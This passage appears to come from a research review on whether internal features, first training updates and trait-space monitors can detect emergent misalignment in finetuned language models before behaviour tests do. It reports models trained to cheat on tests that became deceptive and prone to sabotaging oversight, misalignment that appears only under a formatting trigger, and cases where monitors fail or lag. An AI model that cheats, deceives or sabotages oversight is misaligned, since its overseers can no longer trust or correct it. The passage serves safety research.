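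In one case, the toxic persona feature rose before the standard test detected misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature had already risen substantially, but measured misalignment was still 0%. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

A better behaviour test might also have caught this. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that models trained on as little as 5% insecure code were misaligned when asked to format their answers as Python strings. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under this instruction and almost never without it. The feature may therefore have been responding to existing misalignment that the standard questions didn't trigger.

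Similarly, the feature became more active in a GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tests, although the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more prone to sabotaging oversight. In this case the feature pointed to a real problem, but it took those behaviour tests to identify it.

Nadaf tested whether the first training step could warn of later misalignment. The first update on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the first update on the teaching version did, and the size of this effect on each prompt correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with later changes. But most of that correlation came from some prompts being easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The effect would also be a poor warning sign because an update on harmless chat raised the probability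 of misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code did.

The most direct test of timing comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tracked how four models moved during finetuning along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, and trained a predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from that movement. On new datasets, the predictor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints where that rate exceeded 6% and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251.

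The monitor is accurate, but in 24 runs that became misaligned, it detected the misalignment before the behaviour test in only four. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behaviour test. The monitor also must be trained on earlier runs in which behaviour tests had already measured the misalignment, and it failed on models that were misaligned before the monitored training began.
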